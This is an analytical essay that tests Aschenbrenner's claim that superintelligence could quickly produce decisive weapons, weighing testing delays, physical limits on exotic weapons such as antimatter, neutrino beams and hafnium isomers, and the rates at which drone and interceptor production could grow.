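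Ukraine's drone makers have gone further and cut the cycle to weeks. When Russian jamming blocks a radio link, they change the frequency, the antenna or the software and send the new version to the front, where units quickly report whether it works. When a drone costs a few hundred dollars, many can fail without much loss, and most of the parts come from civilian suppliers. Automated engineers would probably shorten this cycle further, since much of each change is software.

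A country at war can test its weapons at the front, but a leader still at peace has to imitate an enemy, which can take years. The F-35 fighter's final trials, for example, included 64 missions in a simulator that reproduced modern air defences, because the open-air ranges couldn't. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, wrote in its report for 2020 that no other venue except real combat could evaluate the aircraft adequately. The simulator was then more than three years late. Full-rate production was formally approved only in March 2024, according to DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, nine years after the Marine Corps had declared its first F-35s ready for operations.

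### Simulation in place of tests

Aschenbrenner concedes that testing in the physical world is "fundamentally slower" than testing in simulation. In a footnote to "II. From AGI to Superintelligence" in *Situational Awareness*, he calls robots doing physical research at ten times human speed the "slow version" of what he expects. He thinks superintelligences would do as much as possible in simulation, for example with digital twins, which are computer models tied to a particular machine.

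The best evidence that computers could replace much physical testing comes from nuclear weapons. Before 1992, American laboratories designed a weapon, exploded one underground, learned from the result and began again. Designing the measurements for a single test could take nine months to a year. The United States then stopped these tests, and Miller, in *Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing*, judges that it has kept its confidence in the weapons without any test that produced a nuclear yield. According to the Department of Energy (2017), scientists replaced the tests by dividing a weapon's operation into a sequence of steps, studying each with models and experiments, and recombining them in large simulation codes. If computers can replace nuclear explosions, it is reasonable to think they could also replace many tests of missiles and aircraft.

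But the codes depend on past explosions. The simulations use data from the 1,054 American tests between 1945 and 1992, Gizmodo reports. Older codes contained poorly understood quantities that designers adjusted until the results matched the tests. *How Archival Test Data Contribute to Certification* (Mortensen, Scott and Colgate, 2003) discusses the continuing use of those measurements at Los Alamos. The laboratories also still do experiments. Physics Today's *The big science of stockpile stewardship* describes subcritical tests in Nevada, which use real plutonium but stop short of a nuclear explosion.

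Some specialists doubt that even this is enough. Issues in Science and Technology's *The Scientific Foundation for Assessing the Nuclear Performance of Weapons* argues that without data from new nuclear tests, the country may not know about faults in its weapons, especially as it modifies them to extend their lives. More than thirty years without a known failure is weak evidence against this, since the country hasn't detonated any of the weapons in that time. The laboratories have mostly used simulation to maintain designs close to ones they had already exploded, and a completely new kind of weapon would not have an archive of a thousand tests behind it.

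The F-35 simulator also depended on measurements. Engineers had to show that it matched the real aircraft before its results could count, and DOT&E complained that the programme was doing little to plan the flight tests that would supply the data for later versions. Only four of the 48 programmes that GAO reviewed had or planned a complete digital twin. Superintelligent engineers could remove many of the obstacles, such as cost and a shortage of skilled staff. They would still need a physical machine, because GAO defines a digital twin by its live connection to data from the physical object.

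How much testing a simulator can replace depends on what it simulates. Engineers can calculate a missile's flight path very accurately from known equations. But cracks in a turbine blade, unstable burning in a rocket motor and the behaviour of tired soldiers depend on details that somebody has to measure first. More intelligence would help in choosing the most informative measurements, and might reduce a thousand tests to a few dozen.

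### Automated laboratories and a drug trial

Automated laboratories can do physical work quickly when the samples are small. In 2025 researchers at North Carolina State University reported a self-driving chemistry laboratory that gathered at least ten times as much data as earlier automated methods. It monitored reactions continuously instead of waiting for each to finish. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5, connected to a robotic laboratory, had tested more than 36,000 reaction mixtures and cut the cost of producing a protein by 40%.

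Both laboratories handled small volumes of liquid and got results quickly. Explosives chemistry, battery materials and coatings have similar stages, so a weapons programme could gain a lot at the start. Later stages are different because a full-size rocket motor takes up a whole test stand and often can't be fired twice.

Civilian medicine offers a fairly clean test of what happens after AI does the early work. Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI to find both the molecule and the protein it acts on. In an earlier trial, patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98.4 millilitres of lung capacity in 12 weeks, according to Insilico Medicine (2026). In July 2026 the company announced the start of Phase 3, the large final trial, and planned to enrol the first patient by September.

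The final trial has an ordinary design, in which 320 patients receive the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks. According to the company's timetable in Clinical Research News' *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (2026), the last patient will join by November 2028 and the first results will arrive by December 2029. Approval could follow by September 2030, four years after the first patient joins.

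Biology requires only part of this time. Recruiting patients takes about 26 months, treating the last of them and analysing the data takes 13, preparing the application takes three, and the regulator's decision takes six. If enough hospitals recruited everybody in two months, and the application and decision together took one, the process would still take 16 months. That is a third of the planned time, with no change to the medicine or the standard of evidence. To go much faster, doctors would need an early sign that reliably predicts how patients do after a year, and they could establish one only by following earlier patients for that long.

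Weapons have similar waiting times. Rocket propellant ages in storage, metal corrodes at sea and airframes crack after thousands of flights. Engineers can heat or shake samples to speed up the damage, but this works only when they already know that the harsher treatment causes the same kind of failure as normal use. A state that needs a weapon for a single campaign can skip most long-term ageing tests because the weapon doesn't have to work in twenty years, so the drug example probably overstates the delay for weapons.

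### Delays a state in a race could drop

Some waiting times are natural, such as a year of treatment, the hours a casting takes to cool, or a series of experiments in which each depends on the last. Others, such as the queue for a test range, depend on money. Much of the rest comes from rules, annual budgets and caution. GAO's *Beyond Business as Usual* (2026) describes billions of dollars and decades of time wasted in American weapons buying. One programme office told GAO that it needs eight months to a year to hire somebody from outside government, get them a security clearance and teach them the job. With AI staff, an office would have to do this at most once.

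A government that believed it had two years to win would presumably cut much of this process. The United States has begun to do so in peacetime. In May 2025 the Secretary of Defense ordered staff cuts at DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, and in November he told the department to reduce test oversight and simplify its testing requirements. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that staff at the office, which had 173 programmes on its list in 2025, told auditors the cuts make it more likely that troops will receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings.

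The F-35 programme planned to issue software updates every six months. One update needed 12 test versions instead of the planned four, and took 13 months from first test flight to release. DOT&E found that final versions reached units with "minimal, if any, testing" and that pilots and testers then discovered significant faults. AI that writes better code should prevent many such faults, but the same pressure to deliver would apply to hardware, which takes longer to fix.

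Limited testing left serious faults undetected in two American weapons. To save money before the Second World War, the US Navy hardly ever fired its new Mark 14 torpedo with a live warhead. In combat the torpedoes ran too deep, and both kinds of detonator often failed. The Navy took nearly two years of war to correct all the faults, partly because its ordnance officials blamed the submarine crews. The designers of the Polaris missile's warhead added a mechanical safety device while the United States had suspended nuclear tests. In the 1960s engineers discovered that the device could jam, so a large share of the warheads would probably not have exploded.

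In both cases the Navy had time to find the fault and fix it. In a disarming strike, a leader that had skipped the tests might discover such a fault only when its interceptors missed the retaliatory missiles. Conventional war allows more room for error, so a leader could reasonably send in half-tested drones and improve them during the fighting, as Ukraine has done.

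## What physics allows for weapons not yet invented

Testing can't make a weapon work if physics rules it out. Situational Awareness predicts several weapons that nobody has built, which fall into three classes. Some are better versions of existing devices, such as a faster missile interceptor. Others are new devices that rely on known physics, as the atomic bomb did when American engineers began work on it in 1942. The rest need new physics, meaning a force, particle or effect that nobody has observed.

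If a rival made no progress for a hundred years, the leader could probably build improved versions of most existing devices and some of the new devices, but it would have no particular reason to expect success with a weapon that needs new physics. The table sorts the essay's examples, two of which can be read in more than one way.

| Prediction | Class | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| A thousand times more destruction, from a larger arsenal | Better version of a known device | Materials and factories |
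| A thousand times more energy from each kilogram of weapon | New device, known physics | Nobody can make enough antimatter |
| Laser missile defence | Better version of a known device | Spreading of the beam, weather, power |
| New pathogens | New device, known physics | Biology that nobody can yet predict |
| Disabling warheads one by one with a neutrino beam | New device, known physics | Magnets, size and aim |
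| Disabling all warheads at once by some unknown effect | New physics | No sign that the effect exists |

Armed forces already use lasers against drones and small rockets a few kilometres away. Aschenbrenner expects an "invulnerable laser-based missile defense", which would need a much longer range. A laser beam spreads as it travels, and the minimum spread depends on its wavelength and the width of the mirror. With infrared light of one micrometre, a perfect one-metre mirror makes a spot about 2.4 metres across at a distance of 1,000 kilometres. A ten-metre mirror shrinks the spot to 24 centimetres, concentrating the energy a hundredfold. Superintelligent engineers could build wider mirrors and stronger lasers, but they couldn't make a mirror of a given width focus the same light more tightly. Clouds would block a ground-based laser, and nuclear warheads already carry shields against the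 heat of re-entry. A powerful laser defence is possible in principle, but nothing in physics suggests that it would be invulnerable.

New pathogens need no new physics, since evolution produces them all the time. The uncertainty is biological, because nobody can reliably predict how a new disease would spread, and an attacker would have to predict it well enough to protect its own people. Disease is also poorly suited to a disarming strike, because people fall ill over days, while a government can order a nuclear launch within minutes.

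### The energy in a kilogram

Aschenbrenner's most quantitative prediction is of weapons with "thousandfold increases in destructive power". As a precedent, he notes that the hydrogen bomb multiplied the yield of the atomic bomb about a thousandfold in seven years. Whether another such increase is possible depends on whether he means the energy per kilogram of weapon or the total destruction an arsenal can cause.

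The table gives energy per kilogram in kilotons. One kiloton is the energy released by a thousand tons of TNT. The figures for the two weapons are based on the mass of the whole weapon, and the others on the mass of the fuel alone.

| Source of energy | Kilotons per kilogram | Multiple of TNT |
|---|---|---|
| TNT | 0.000001 | 1 |
| Hiroshima bomb | 0.0034 | 3,400 |
| Best thermonuclear warheads | about 5 | 5 million |
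| Complete fission of uranium or plutonium | about 18 | 18 million |
| Complete fusion of deuterium and tritium | about 80 | 80 million |
| Annihilation of matter with antimatter | about 21,500 | 21.5 billion |

The figure for annihilation follows from Einstein's formula *E* = *mc*². One kilogram multiplied by the square of the speed of light gives 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, or about 21,500 kilotons at 4.184 × 10¹² joules per kiloton. No process can release more energy from a kilogram, because all of the mass has become energy.

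Weapons designers have already made two jumps of more than a thousandfold in energy per kilogram. The Hiroshima bomb released about 3,400 times as much energy as its own weight of TNT, and the best thermonuclear warheads release about 1,500 times as much per kilogram as that bomb did. A third jump, from 5 to 5,000 kilotons per kilogram, would require about 60 times the energy of complete fusion. Even fusing hydrogen all the way to iron, the most tightly bound common element, would release only about 200 kilotons per kilogram. Designers are also close to the practical limit for nuclear weapons, which is 6 kilotons per kilogram according to physics.info. The best American design had a predicted yield of 5.1 kilotons per kilogram, according to the encyclopedia article *Nuclear weapon yield*.

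Only antimatter could supply a thousandfold gain in energy per kilogram. No one can mine antimatter, so a state would have to make every gram, using at least as much energy as the weapon would later release. At perfect efficiency, a one-gigawatt power station would need about 50 hours to make one gram, which would explode with a force of 43 kilotons. Existing accelerators convert less than a billionth of their energy into antimatter, and at one billionth the same station would need more than five million years. Superintelligence might greatly improve this efficiency, but it would have to raise it by a factor of many millions and then find a way to store the antimatter safely inside a weapon.

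A thousandfold gain in total destruction requires no new discovery in physics. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2013), in *Kilotons per kilogram*, notes that designers can make a nuclear weapon almost as powerful as they like if they accept more weight. But larger bombs are an inefficient way to destroy more, because the radius of destruction grows roughly with the cube root of the yield. A bomb a thousand times as powerful reaches about ten times as far and destroys about a hundred times the area, while a thousand bombs of the original size can destroy a thousand times the area. Aschenbrenner himself suggests that new kinds of nuclear weapon might let arsenals grow by orders of magnitude.

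The world has about 12,000 nuclear warheads, so a thousandfold increase would mean 12 million. Building that many would be a huge industrial task, but it is physically possible. It would add little to the leader's military position, because a few hundred warheads can already destroy the main cities of any country. An attacker with millions would still have to find the rival's submarines and missile launchers.

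### A neutrino beam through the Earth

Physicists have published a scheme for something close to remotely deactivating all nuclear weapons, which sounds like the least plausible of Aschenbrenner's examples. In *Destruction of Nuclear Bombs Using Ultra-High Energy Neutrino Beam* (2003), Sugawara, Hagura and Sanami proposed destroying warheads from the other side of the planet.

Neutrinos are particles that pass through almost everything. About 10²¹ of them go through a person's body in a lifetime, and roughly one interacts with an atom there, according to the physicist Sean Carroll's *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (2021). Neutrinos are more likely to interact at higher energies. Sugawara and his co-authors choose about 1,000 TeV, or 10¹⁵ electronvolts (a chemical reaction releases a few electronvolts per molecule). At that energy, a neutrino travels about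 one Earth diameter on average before it hits something.

An accelerator would store muons, heavier relatives of the electron, in an enormous ring. Muons decay quickly and emit neutrinos in the direction they are travelling, so a straight section of the ring would produce a narrow beam. Operators would point this section down through the Earth at the warhead. Most of the neutrinos would pass through the Earth or hit rock too far from the warhead to affect it. About one in ten million would interact within the last few metres before the warhead and produce a shower of other particles. The shower would cause fissions in the warhead, heating it until its conventional explosive ignited.

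Sugawara and colleagues estimate that this would take a beam of 10¹⁴ neutrinos a second about 100 seconds. The warhead would then go off at about 3% of its full strength, although they don't know what would happen to a hydrogen bomb. If the warhead's owner stored the plutonium apart from the explosive, the beam would need about 1,000 seconds to melt the plutonium.

With magnets of about 10 tesla, somewhat stronger than those in today's largest accelerator, the ring would be about 1,000 kilometres around, a size they called "totally ridiculous". The machine would cost $100 billion or more and might draw over 50 gigawatts, which by their figures is more than the total power of Great Britain. They doubted that any single country could afford it and thought the necessary research might take a century.

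Cost and power are less of an obstacle in the future Aschenbrenner expects. He describes a single AI computing cluster that costs a trillion dollars and uses 100 gigawatts, ten times the minimum cost estimated for the beam and twice its estimated power. A state that could build such a cluster could probably pay for the beam.

Magnets with a field ten times stronger would shrink the ring to about 100 kilometres, but they are harder to get. A magnetic field pushes outwards on the coil that produces it, with a pressure that grows with the square of the field. At 100 tesla the pressure is about 40,000 atmospheres, more than ordinary steel can withstand. Laboratories have reached about 100 tesla without destroying the magnet, but only for a fraction of a second. A superintelligence would have to find a material or design that could sustain such a field for minutes at a time, and nobody knows whether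 one exists.

A lower-energy beam would take much longer to work. The energy it delivers to the target falls with the fourth power of the neutrinos' energy, partly because the beam spreads out more and partly because the neutrinos interact less. At 100 TeV, a tenth of the proposed energy, the beam would need 10,000 times as long, or about 12 days instead of 100 seconds. Sugawara and colleagues note that a more accurate calculation might allow 300 TeV, but the beam would then have to be 27 times as intense.

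Even a finished machine would be a poor weapon for a disarming strike. The beam would be about a metre wide at the target, so the attacker would have to know every warhead's location to within a metre. A submarine moving at five knots covers 2.6 metres a second and would leave the beam almost at once. The beam could attack only one place at a time, so at 100 seconds each, 600 warheads would take nearly 17 hours, not counting the time to re-aim the ring. If the first warhead was a 20-kiloton bomb, it would explode with the force of 600 tons of TNT, which would alert the rival and leave it hours to launch the others. The rival could also see the ring under construction for years.

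In *Neutrino Counter Nuclear Weapon* (2008), Tang proposes a cheaper alternative in which a beam of neutrinos and a beam of antineutrinos cross at the warhead and annihilate each other, releasing radiation. He treats the probability of interaction at the right energy as 1, which isn't realistic because the measured probability has a finite peak and two such thin beams would pass through each other with almost no collisions. Tang's calculation therefore gives no reason to think that a small machine could replace the enormous one.

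### The hafnium bomb

The neutrino beam never attracted a weapons programme, but the hafnium bomb, a much less sound idea, did. Some atomic nuclei can stay for years in excited states called isomers. One isomer of the metal hafnium has a half-life of 31 years and stores 2.45 million electronvolts per nucleus, so a kilogram holds as much energy as about 320 tons of TNT. This is only a fifteenth of what the best thermonuclear warheads release per kilogram, but a hafnium weapon might work at a size too small for an ordinary nuclear bomb. It would need a trigger that made the nuclei release their energy all at once.

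In 1999 a team led by Carl Collins at the University of Texas at Dallas reported that it had found one. It had irradiated less than a microgram of the isomer with a dental X-ray machine and seen a few per cent more gamma rays at two energies. The increase was less than three standard deviations above the background. Other physicists soon pointed out that the result required the nuclei to absorb X-rays a million times more readily than theory predicted, according to Physics Today's *Conflicting Results on a Long-Lived Nuclear Isomer of Hafnium Have Wider Implications* (2004).

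The Pentagon was interested anyway. In *The Strange Tale of the Hafnium Bomb*, the physicist Peter Zimmerman recalls a briefing at which officials described a five-pound hafnium grenade with a yield of two kilotons. That is nearly three times the energy in five pounds of pure isomer, which is only about 0.7 kilotons. It was also unclear how a soldier could throw the grenade far enough to survive the blast. Officials later reduced the estimate to two tons of TNT.

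Zimmerman, then a government science adviser, worried about dismissing a real discovery. In 1939 a US admiral, Stanford Hooper, had turned away Enrico Fermi, who came to discuss explosives based on uranium fission. So Zimmerman asked JASON, a group of leading scientists who advise the government, to examine the evidence. JASON found the experiment inconclusive and the result implausible, and suggested a better test.

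According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Physicists Challenge Reports of Accelerated Decay of Nuclear Excited State* (2001), a team from three national laboratories then used an X-ray source at Argonne that was more than 100,000 times as intense as the dental machine. It found no effect. Collins objected that the aluminium in the target had blocked the X-rays that mattered. The team changed the target, repeated the experiment in 2002 and again found no effect.

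Collins reported a new positive result from a laboratory in Japan, but his own figures implied that the process would use 16 million electronvolts of X-rays for every 2.45 million released, which ruled it out as a useful energy source. An explosion would also need a chain reaction, in which the energy from each nucleus triggered others. Physics Today reported that William Herrmannsfeldt, a physicist on the Pentagon's hafnium panel, had calculated that this was impossible because too much of the energy would go into the surrounding electrons.

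DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had planned to spend $30 million on isomers over two years, but cut this by about half in 2004. Congress later barred the Defense Department from spending money on them. Physicists are still looking for a way to trigger the release of an isomer's energy. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Isomer depletion via nuclear excitation by inelastic electron scattering*, calculate how well electrons might trigger it, and describe efficient, controllable release as a goal not yet reached.

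Automated researchers would probably have settled the matter sooner, because it took only some theory and two careful experiments. They would have reached the same answer, so more intelligence would have ended the programme earlier and saved money without producing a bomb.

### What known physics leaves open

Carroll has a general argument against expecting weapons from new physics that a superintelligence might discover. He claims that physicists already know all the basic laws that matter for everyday life, in which he includes chemistry, biology, technology and nuclear reactions.

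Carroll's argument starts from quantum field theory, the framework that describes particles and forces. Such a theory includes the range of energies at which it should hold. Newton's theory of gravity included no such limit, so physicists could learn where it failed only by observing a failure. Experiments have tested the current theory up to about 10¹¹ electronvolts per particle. Nuclear reactions involve around 10⁸ or less, and Carroll sets the upper limit of the everyday range at 10⁹, so both lie well inside the tested region.

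Carroll then considers whether experiments might have missed a particle or force. If an unknown particle affected ordinary matter, colliding ordinary particles should also create it. Measurements at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, rule out unknown particles of moderate mass that interact with matter even as weakly as neutrinos do. Experiments also show that any new force with a range above a tenth of a millimetre must be weaker than gravity. Heavier particles may well exist, but they would be extremely rare in nature or decay almost as soon as an accelerator made them.

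An undiscovered ray that disables warheads seems unlikely, because it would have to pass through rock and steel almost unaffected and then act strongly on the warhead. Neutrinos pass through rock and steel because they interact so weakly with matter, but for the same reason, disabling a warhead with them would take an impractical machine. A new particle that interacted even more weakly would be still harder to use. Carroll thinks the discovery of the pion in 1947 was arguably the last advance in fundamental physics that anyone has put to technological use.

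His argument leaves much to be discovered within the known laws. In *Seriously, The Laws Underlying The Physics of Everyday Life Really Are Completely Understood* (2010), a post on his blog Preposterous Universe, he compares the laws to the rules of chess, which a person can know without being a grandmaster. He lists high-temperature superconductivity, consciousness and a cure for cancer among the things that physicists can't explain or produce from the laws. A superintelligence could be far better than any human at working out what the laws allow, and it might find stronger materials, better batteries, more sensitive detectors or new drugs without any change to the laws.

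The neutrino beam is partly outside the range Carroll covers. A collision between one of its neutrinos and a proton in the rock would have about 10¹² electronvolts available, ten times his limit for tested physics. Sugawara and his co-authors mention that neutrinos might interact more strongly at high energies if space has extra dimensions, which would make their machine easier to build. New physics could help a weapon in principle, but the attacker would first need an accelerator similar to the one that makes the scheme impractical.

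### Fission as a surprise

Physicists have wrongly believed before that their knowledge was nearly complete. Computational Complexity's *Physics of Everday Life* (2019), a post on a computer science blog, objects that leading thinkers could have made Carroll's claim at many times in history, including after Newton. Carroll acknowledges this record in *The Laws Underlying The Physics of Everyday Life Are Completely Understood* (2010), where he calls physicists "infamous" for announcing that they have nearly figured everything out. He answers that the physics of 1900 couldn't explain why the Sun shines or why tables are solid, but today nobody can point to an everyday phenomenon that conflicts with the known laws.

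Fission is the best test of this disagreement, because it was a surprise and became the basis of a decisive weapon. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, dismissed hopes of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons, which meant the nuclei had split. The United States destroyed Hiroshima with a fission bomb six years and eight months later.

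But physicists had long known that the energy was there. Winston Churchill wondered in 1924 whether a bomb the size of an orange might have the force of a thousand tons of cordite, a passage that Situational Awareness quotes. Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, before anyone knew of a nucleus that would sustain one. After fission was discovered, Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch needed only weeks to explain it with an existing model of the nucleus. Fission was a new behaviour of known particles, so even a discovery that large would be compatible with Carroll's claim if it happened today.

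A similar surprise in energy sources is less likely now. Physicists have measured the masses of thousands of kinds of nuclei, and can use those masses to calculate how much energy any reaction between these nuclei would release. Someone might still find a new way to trigger a release, as Collins hoped to, but the energy released couldn't exceed the limits in the table. Surprises in materials are more plausible. Physicists didn't predict the high-temperature superconductors that two researchers discovered in 1986, and they still lack a complete theory of them. Engineers needed decades to turn these brittle materials into practical wire for strong magnets.

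Fission is also a dangerous precedent, because people can use it to defend almost any proposal. US officials put isomer weapons on an export control list while admitting that such weapons were impossible at the time. Zimmerman reports that they argued that less than seven years had passed between the discovery of fission and Hiroshima. But laboratories in several countries confirmed fission within weeks of hearing about it, whereas the effect reported in hafnium disappeared in better experiments.

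Even a real discovery of this size might come too late. At ten times the historical pace, the period from the discovery of fission to Hiroshima would shrink to eight months, well within the lead Aschenbrenner describes. But faster thinking would have done much less to shorten the Manhattan Project's production of uranium and plutonium. The leader would also have to make the discovery early in its lead, and it couldn't plan when that would happen.

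The hydrogen bomb took longer than Aschenbrenner's seven years suggest. The idea dated from 1942, but American scientists treated it as a long-term project for years (Wellerstein, 2026, *The unredacted General Advisory Committee report on the hydrogen bomb*), and the United States didn't test the first large device until 1952. Aschenbrenner's argument is strongest for this kind of problem. A superintelligence might have found the missing design much sooner, since physics allowed it all along and a lot of the work was calculation.

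### Whether ordinary advances are enough

Aschenbrenner makes his case mainly with sensors, drones and interceptors, so it doesn't depend on the exotic weapons. He replies on that basis that "no godlike advances are necessary".

He is right about conventional war. The coalition in the Gulf War had guided bombs, early stealth aircraft and tank sights that worked at night. None of these required a discovery in fundamental physics, and a state with many more such improvements could plausibly win just as easily. The limits on energy per kilogram hardly matter here, because a bomb that lands ten times closer to its target can do the same damage with far less explosive.

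The reply is much weaker for a disarming strike. Sensors, drones and interceptors are known devices, but better versions can still run into physical limits. A quiet submarine may give off too little signal to detect, a tiny drone can carry only a small amount of energy, and an interceptor has only minutes to reach its target. A disarming strike must miss almost nothing, so even improvements to familiar devices may have to be enormous.

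Where ordinary improvements fall short, Aschenbrenner can still appeal to the "completely new paradigms" he expects from superintelligence. This assumes that a device nobody can describe is feasible. He may be right, as anyone who predicted a nuclear weapon in 1937 would have been, but a government that relied on this assumption could not estimate whether the device would arrive in two years, in fifty or never.

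## From weapon designs to fielded forces

Once a design works, manufacturers have to produce it in quantity. For a missile interceptor, toolmakers first produce moulds, jigs and test rigs, using precision machine tools that may have a waiting list. Chemical plants supply explosive and propellant, and workers cast the propellant into rocket motors, where it takes days to cure. Other firms supply chips, sensors, batteries and electric motors. The strongest magnets in the electric motors contain rare earths, and China makes about nine-tenths of these magnets. Once the finished missiles reach military units, crews have to learn to fire them and commanders need a plan for using them.

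A shortage of one part can delay even a very simple weapon. In 2026 the Pentagon ordered 22,320 small attack drones from 11 companies, with delivery due within four and a half months. After more than five months the companies had delivered 13,440, and only three had filled their orders, according to Roblin (2026), in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*. Roblin thinks the likely cause was a shortage of motors, batteries, chips and sensors, because American law bars the cheap Chinese parts that Ukraine and Russia use. The designs already existed and had flown in a competition, so better designers wouldn't have helped much.

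### Current output

Aschenbrenner's argument requires billions of drones and millions of missile interceptors. Ukraine, the best-documented large producer of military drones, made 800,000 in 2023, 2.2 million in 2024 and at least 4 million in 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026*. By July 2026 it was making 10 million a year and intended to reach 20 million, President Zelensky said in *Our Ultimate Goal Is Not Russia without Gasoline, but Ukraine without Russia* (2026). *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) is consistent with his figure. It reports that the defense ministry's purchasing agency had received almost 3.7 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025. Foreign money paid for part of the increase.

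Ukraine's commander-in-chief estimates that in 2026 Russia plans to make 7.3 million FPV drones, which pilots steer through an onboard camera (Kyiv Post, *Russia Plans 7.3 Million FPV Drones in 2026, Syrsky Warns*). The United States makes about 100,000 combat drones a year, Euromaidan Press reports. The Pentagon wants more than 200,000 by 2027 from the programme that placed the delayed orders (Harper 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*).

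China doesn't publish its output of military drones. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that the world made about 16 million drones of all kinds in 2025, but doesn't break the total down by country. Chinese companies make most civilian drones, and many military drones contain Chinese parts.

Nearly all these drones are small and fly only short distances. In the Pentagon's second competition, officials were pleased that all 11 models tested at long distance reached 15 kilometres. Russia's Geran drones, which can fly more than 1,000 kilometres, are the more useful comparison for a war across the Pacific. Their main factory, at Yelabuga, reportedly makes only about 5,500 a month, or 66,000 a year. According to the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, the factory relies on Chinese parts and machine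 tools and has reportedly recruited up to 12,000 North Korean workers.

Interceptor production is far smaller. Lockheed Martin (2026) says it delivered 620 PAC-3 MSE missiles, the main interceptor for the Patriot air defence system, in 2025. Under a seven-year agreement, it will expand its capacity to about 2,000 a year. Tom Karako, a missile defence expert at CSIS, told Breaking Defense (2026) that this target probably reflects "the limits of the possible" and that demand is higher. The Pentagon also wants to raise production of THAAD, a longer-range interceptor, from 96 to 400 a year, according to the Washington Examiner's *Rebuilding US munitions stockpiles used in Iran war could take years*. Neither interceptor is designed to stop intercontinental ballistic missiles.

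The 2026 war with Iran showed how small the stocks were. The United States used more than 1,000 Patriot interceptors and received 172 in that fiscal year, according to CSIS figures in Axios' *Iran war drives multi-year missile defense gap* (2026). More money increases production only after a delay. Experts told Breaking Defense (2025) that THAAD interceptors bought in 2021 would arrive in April 2027. Defense One (2026) reports that Northrop Grumman, which makes rocket motors, needed a billion-dollar investment and several years to double its output, and hopes to have tripled it by 2027.

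The table shows how many times output would have to double to reach a billion drones or a million interceptors a year.

| Weapon | Output a year | Doublings needed |
|---|---|---|
| Drones of all kinds, world, 2025 | 16 million | 6.0 |
| Ukrainian drones, mid-2026 | 10 million | 6.6 |
| American combat drones | 100,000 | 13.3 |
| Russian Geran drones, Yelabuga | 66,000 | 13.9 |
| PAC-3 MSE interceptors, 2025 | 620 | 10.7 |
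| THAAD interceptors, before expansion | 96 | 13.3 |

### Eight doublings

A state that made four million drones a year, as Ukraine did in 2025, would have to double its output eight times to reach a billion a year. This would take eight years if output doubled every year, or two years if it doubled every quarter. Two years is within the lead of one to three years that Aschenbrenner discusses, so his argument depends on output growing about sixteenfold a year.

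American aircraft production in the Second World War is the usual example of fast mobilisation. Factories built about 12,800 aircraft in 1940 and 96,300 in 1944, slightly less than three doublings in four years. The 1940 total includes civilian aircraft, so military output grew faster than this. The aircraft also became much heavier. Denain and Rivière collected other wartime cases, some with much higher growth. The next table shows how long eight doublings would take at several of these rates and at Ukraine's average rate since 2023.

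| Case | Growth per year | Time for eight doublings |
|---|---|---|
| American aircraft, 1940–44 | 1.7 times | 11 years |
| Ukrainian drones, 2023–26 | 2.3 times | 6.6 years |
| American fighters, Second World War | 2.8 times | 5.4 years |
| American tanks, Second World War | 4.5 times | 3.7 years |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | 4.7 times | 3.6 years |
| One doubling a quarter | 16 times | 2 years |

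Even the fastest-growing wartime industries grew at less than a third of the necessary rate, and they started from low output, when doubling is easiest. The United States also starts far behind Ukraine. From 100,000 drones a year, it would need 3.3 years to reach a billion a year, even if output doubled every quarter.

Parts and money are smaller obstacles than these growth rates suggest. A small attack drone might carry a 0.15 kilowatt-hour battery, so a billion drones would need 150 million kilowatt-hours of batteries, or 7.5% of the two billion Denain and Rivière say the world makes each year. They would also need one billion of the seven billion cameras made each year. At $500 each, a billion drones would cost $500 billion, a third of the $1.5 trillion defence budget President Trump has proposed. At $3,000 each, the price the US Department of War hopes to reach in its own programme, they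 would cost twice that budget.

Denain and Rivière estimate how many drones the world could make each year by the end of 2030 if demand for robots jumped at the end of 2027. They think 100 to 200 million is achievable, 300 to 500 million is ambitious but physically plausible, and a billion "still looks hard", mainly because of limits on the production of propellers and possibly chips. They assume that ordinary people run the factories, so a superintelligence that organised suppliers better might exceed their estimate. Manufacturers already know how to make propellers, so the only uncertainty is how quickly they could increase production.

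A leader may not need a billion drones. Ten million long-range drones would overwhelm most of today's conventional defences, and that would take about seven doublings of the output at Yelabuga.

### Robots that build robots

*Situational Awareness* describes an industrial explosion that would exceed wartime rates because robots would remove the shortage of workers. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought describe such an explosion in three stages, which Davidson also discusses with his colleague Will MacAskill in *When will AI transform the physical world?*

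In the first stage, AI directs human workers. It tells inexperienced workers what to do next, arranges the supply chain and keeps machines running. Davidson and Hadshar think this could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. In the second stage, robots replace the workers, and factories, robots and power stations together copy themselves about once a year. The third stage is atomically precise manufacturing, in which tiny machines assemble products from individual atoms and could eventually double in number within days or weeks.

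The second stage has the best quantitative support. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what 402 industries buy from each other. Binder, who works at the funder Coefficient Giving, calculates how fast the economy could grow if machines did all the work and nearly everything it produced went into making more machines. In his calculation, output doubles roughly every year, or in well under two years with construction delays. Making robots and chips ten times as expensive hardly changes the result, because they are a small share of output. The calculation needs no new technology, so it doesn't depend on the accelerated research that the earlier steps of Aschenbrenner's argument require.

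The economy would take time to reach that rate. In Binder's model of the transition, overall production at first takes several years to double, because there are few robots and few machine tools to make more. Electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in the next two. A lead of one to three years would therefore mostly pass while growth was still slow. The government could give weapons priority over other goods, as it did in 1942, but that would take machine tools from the factories meant to make growth explosive.

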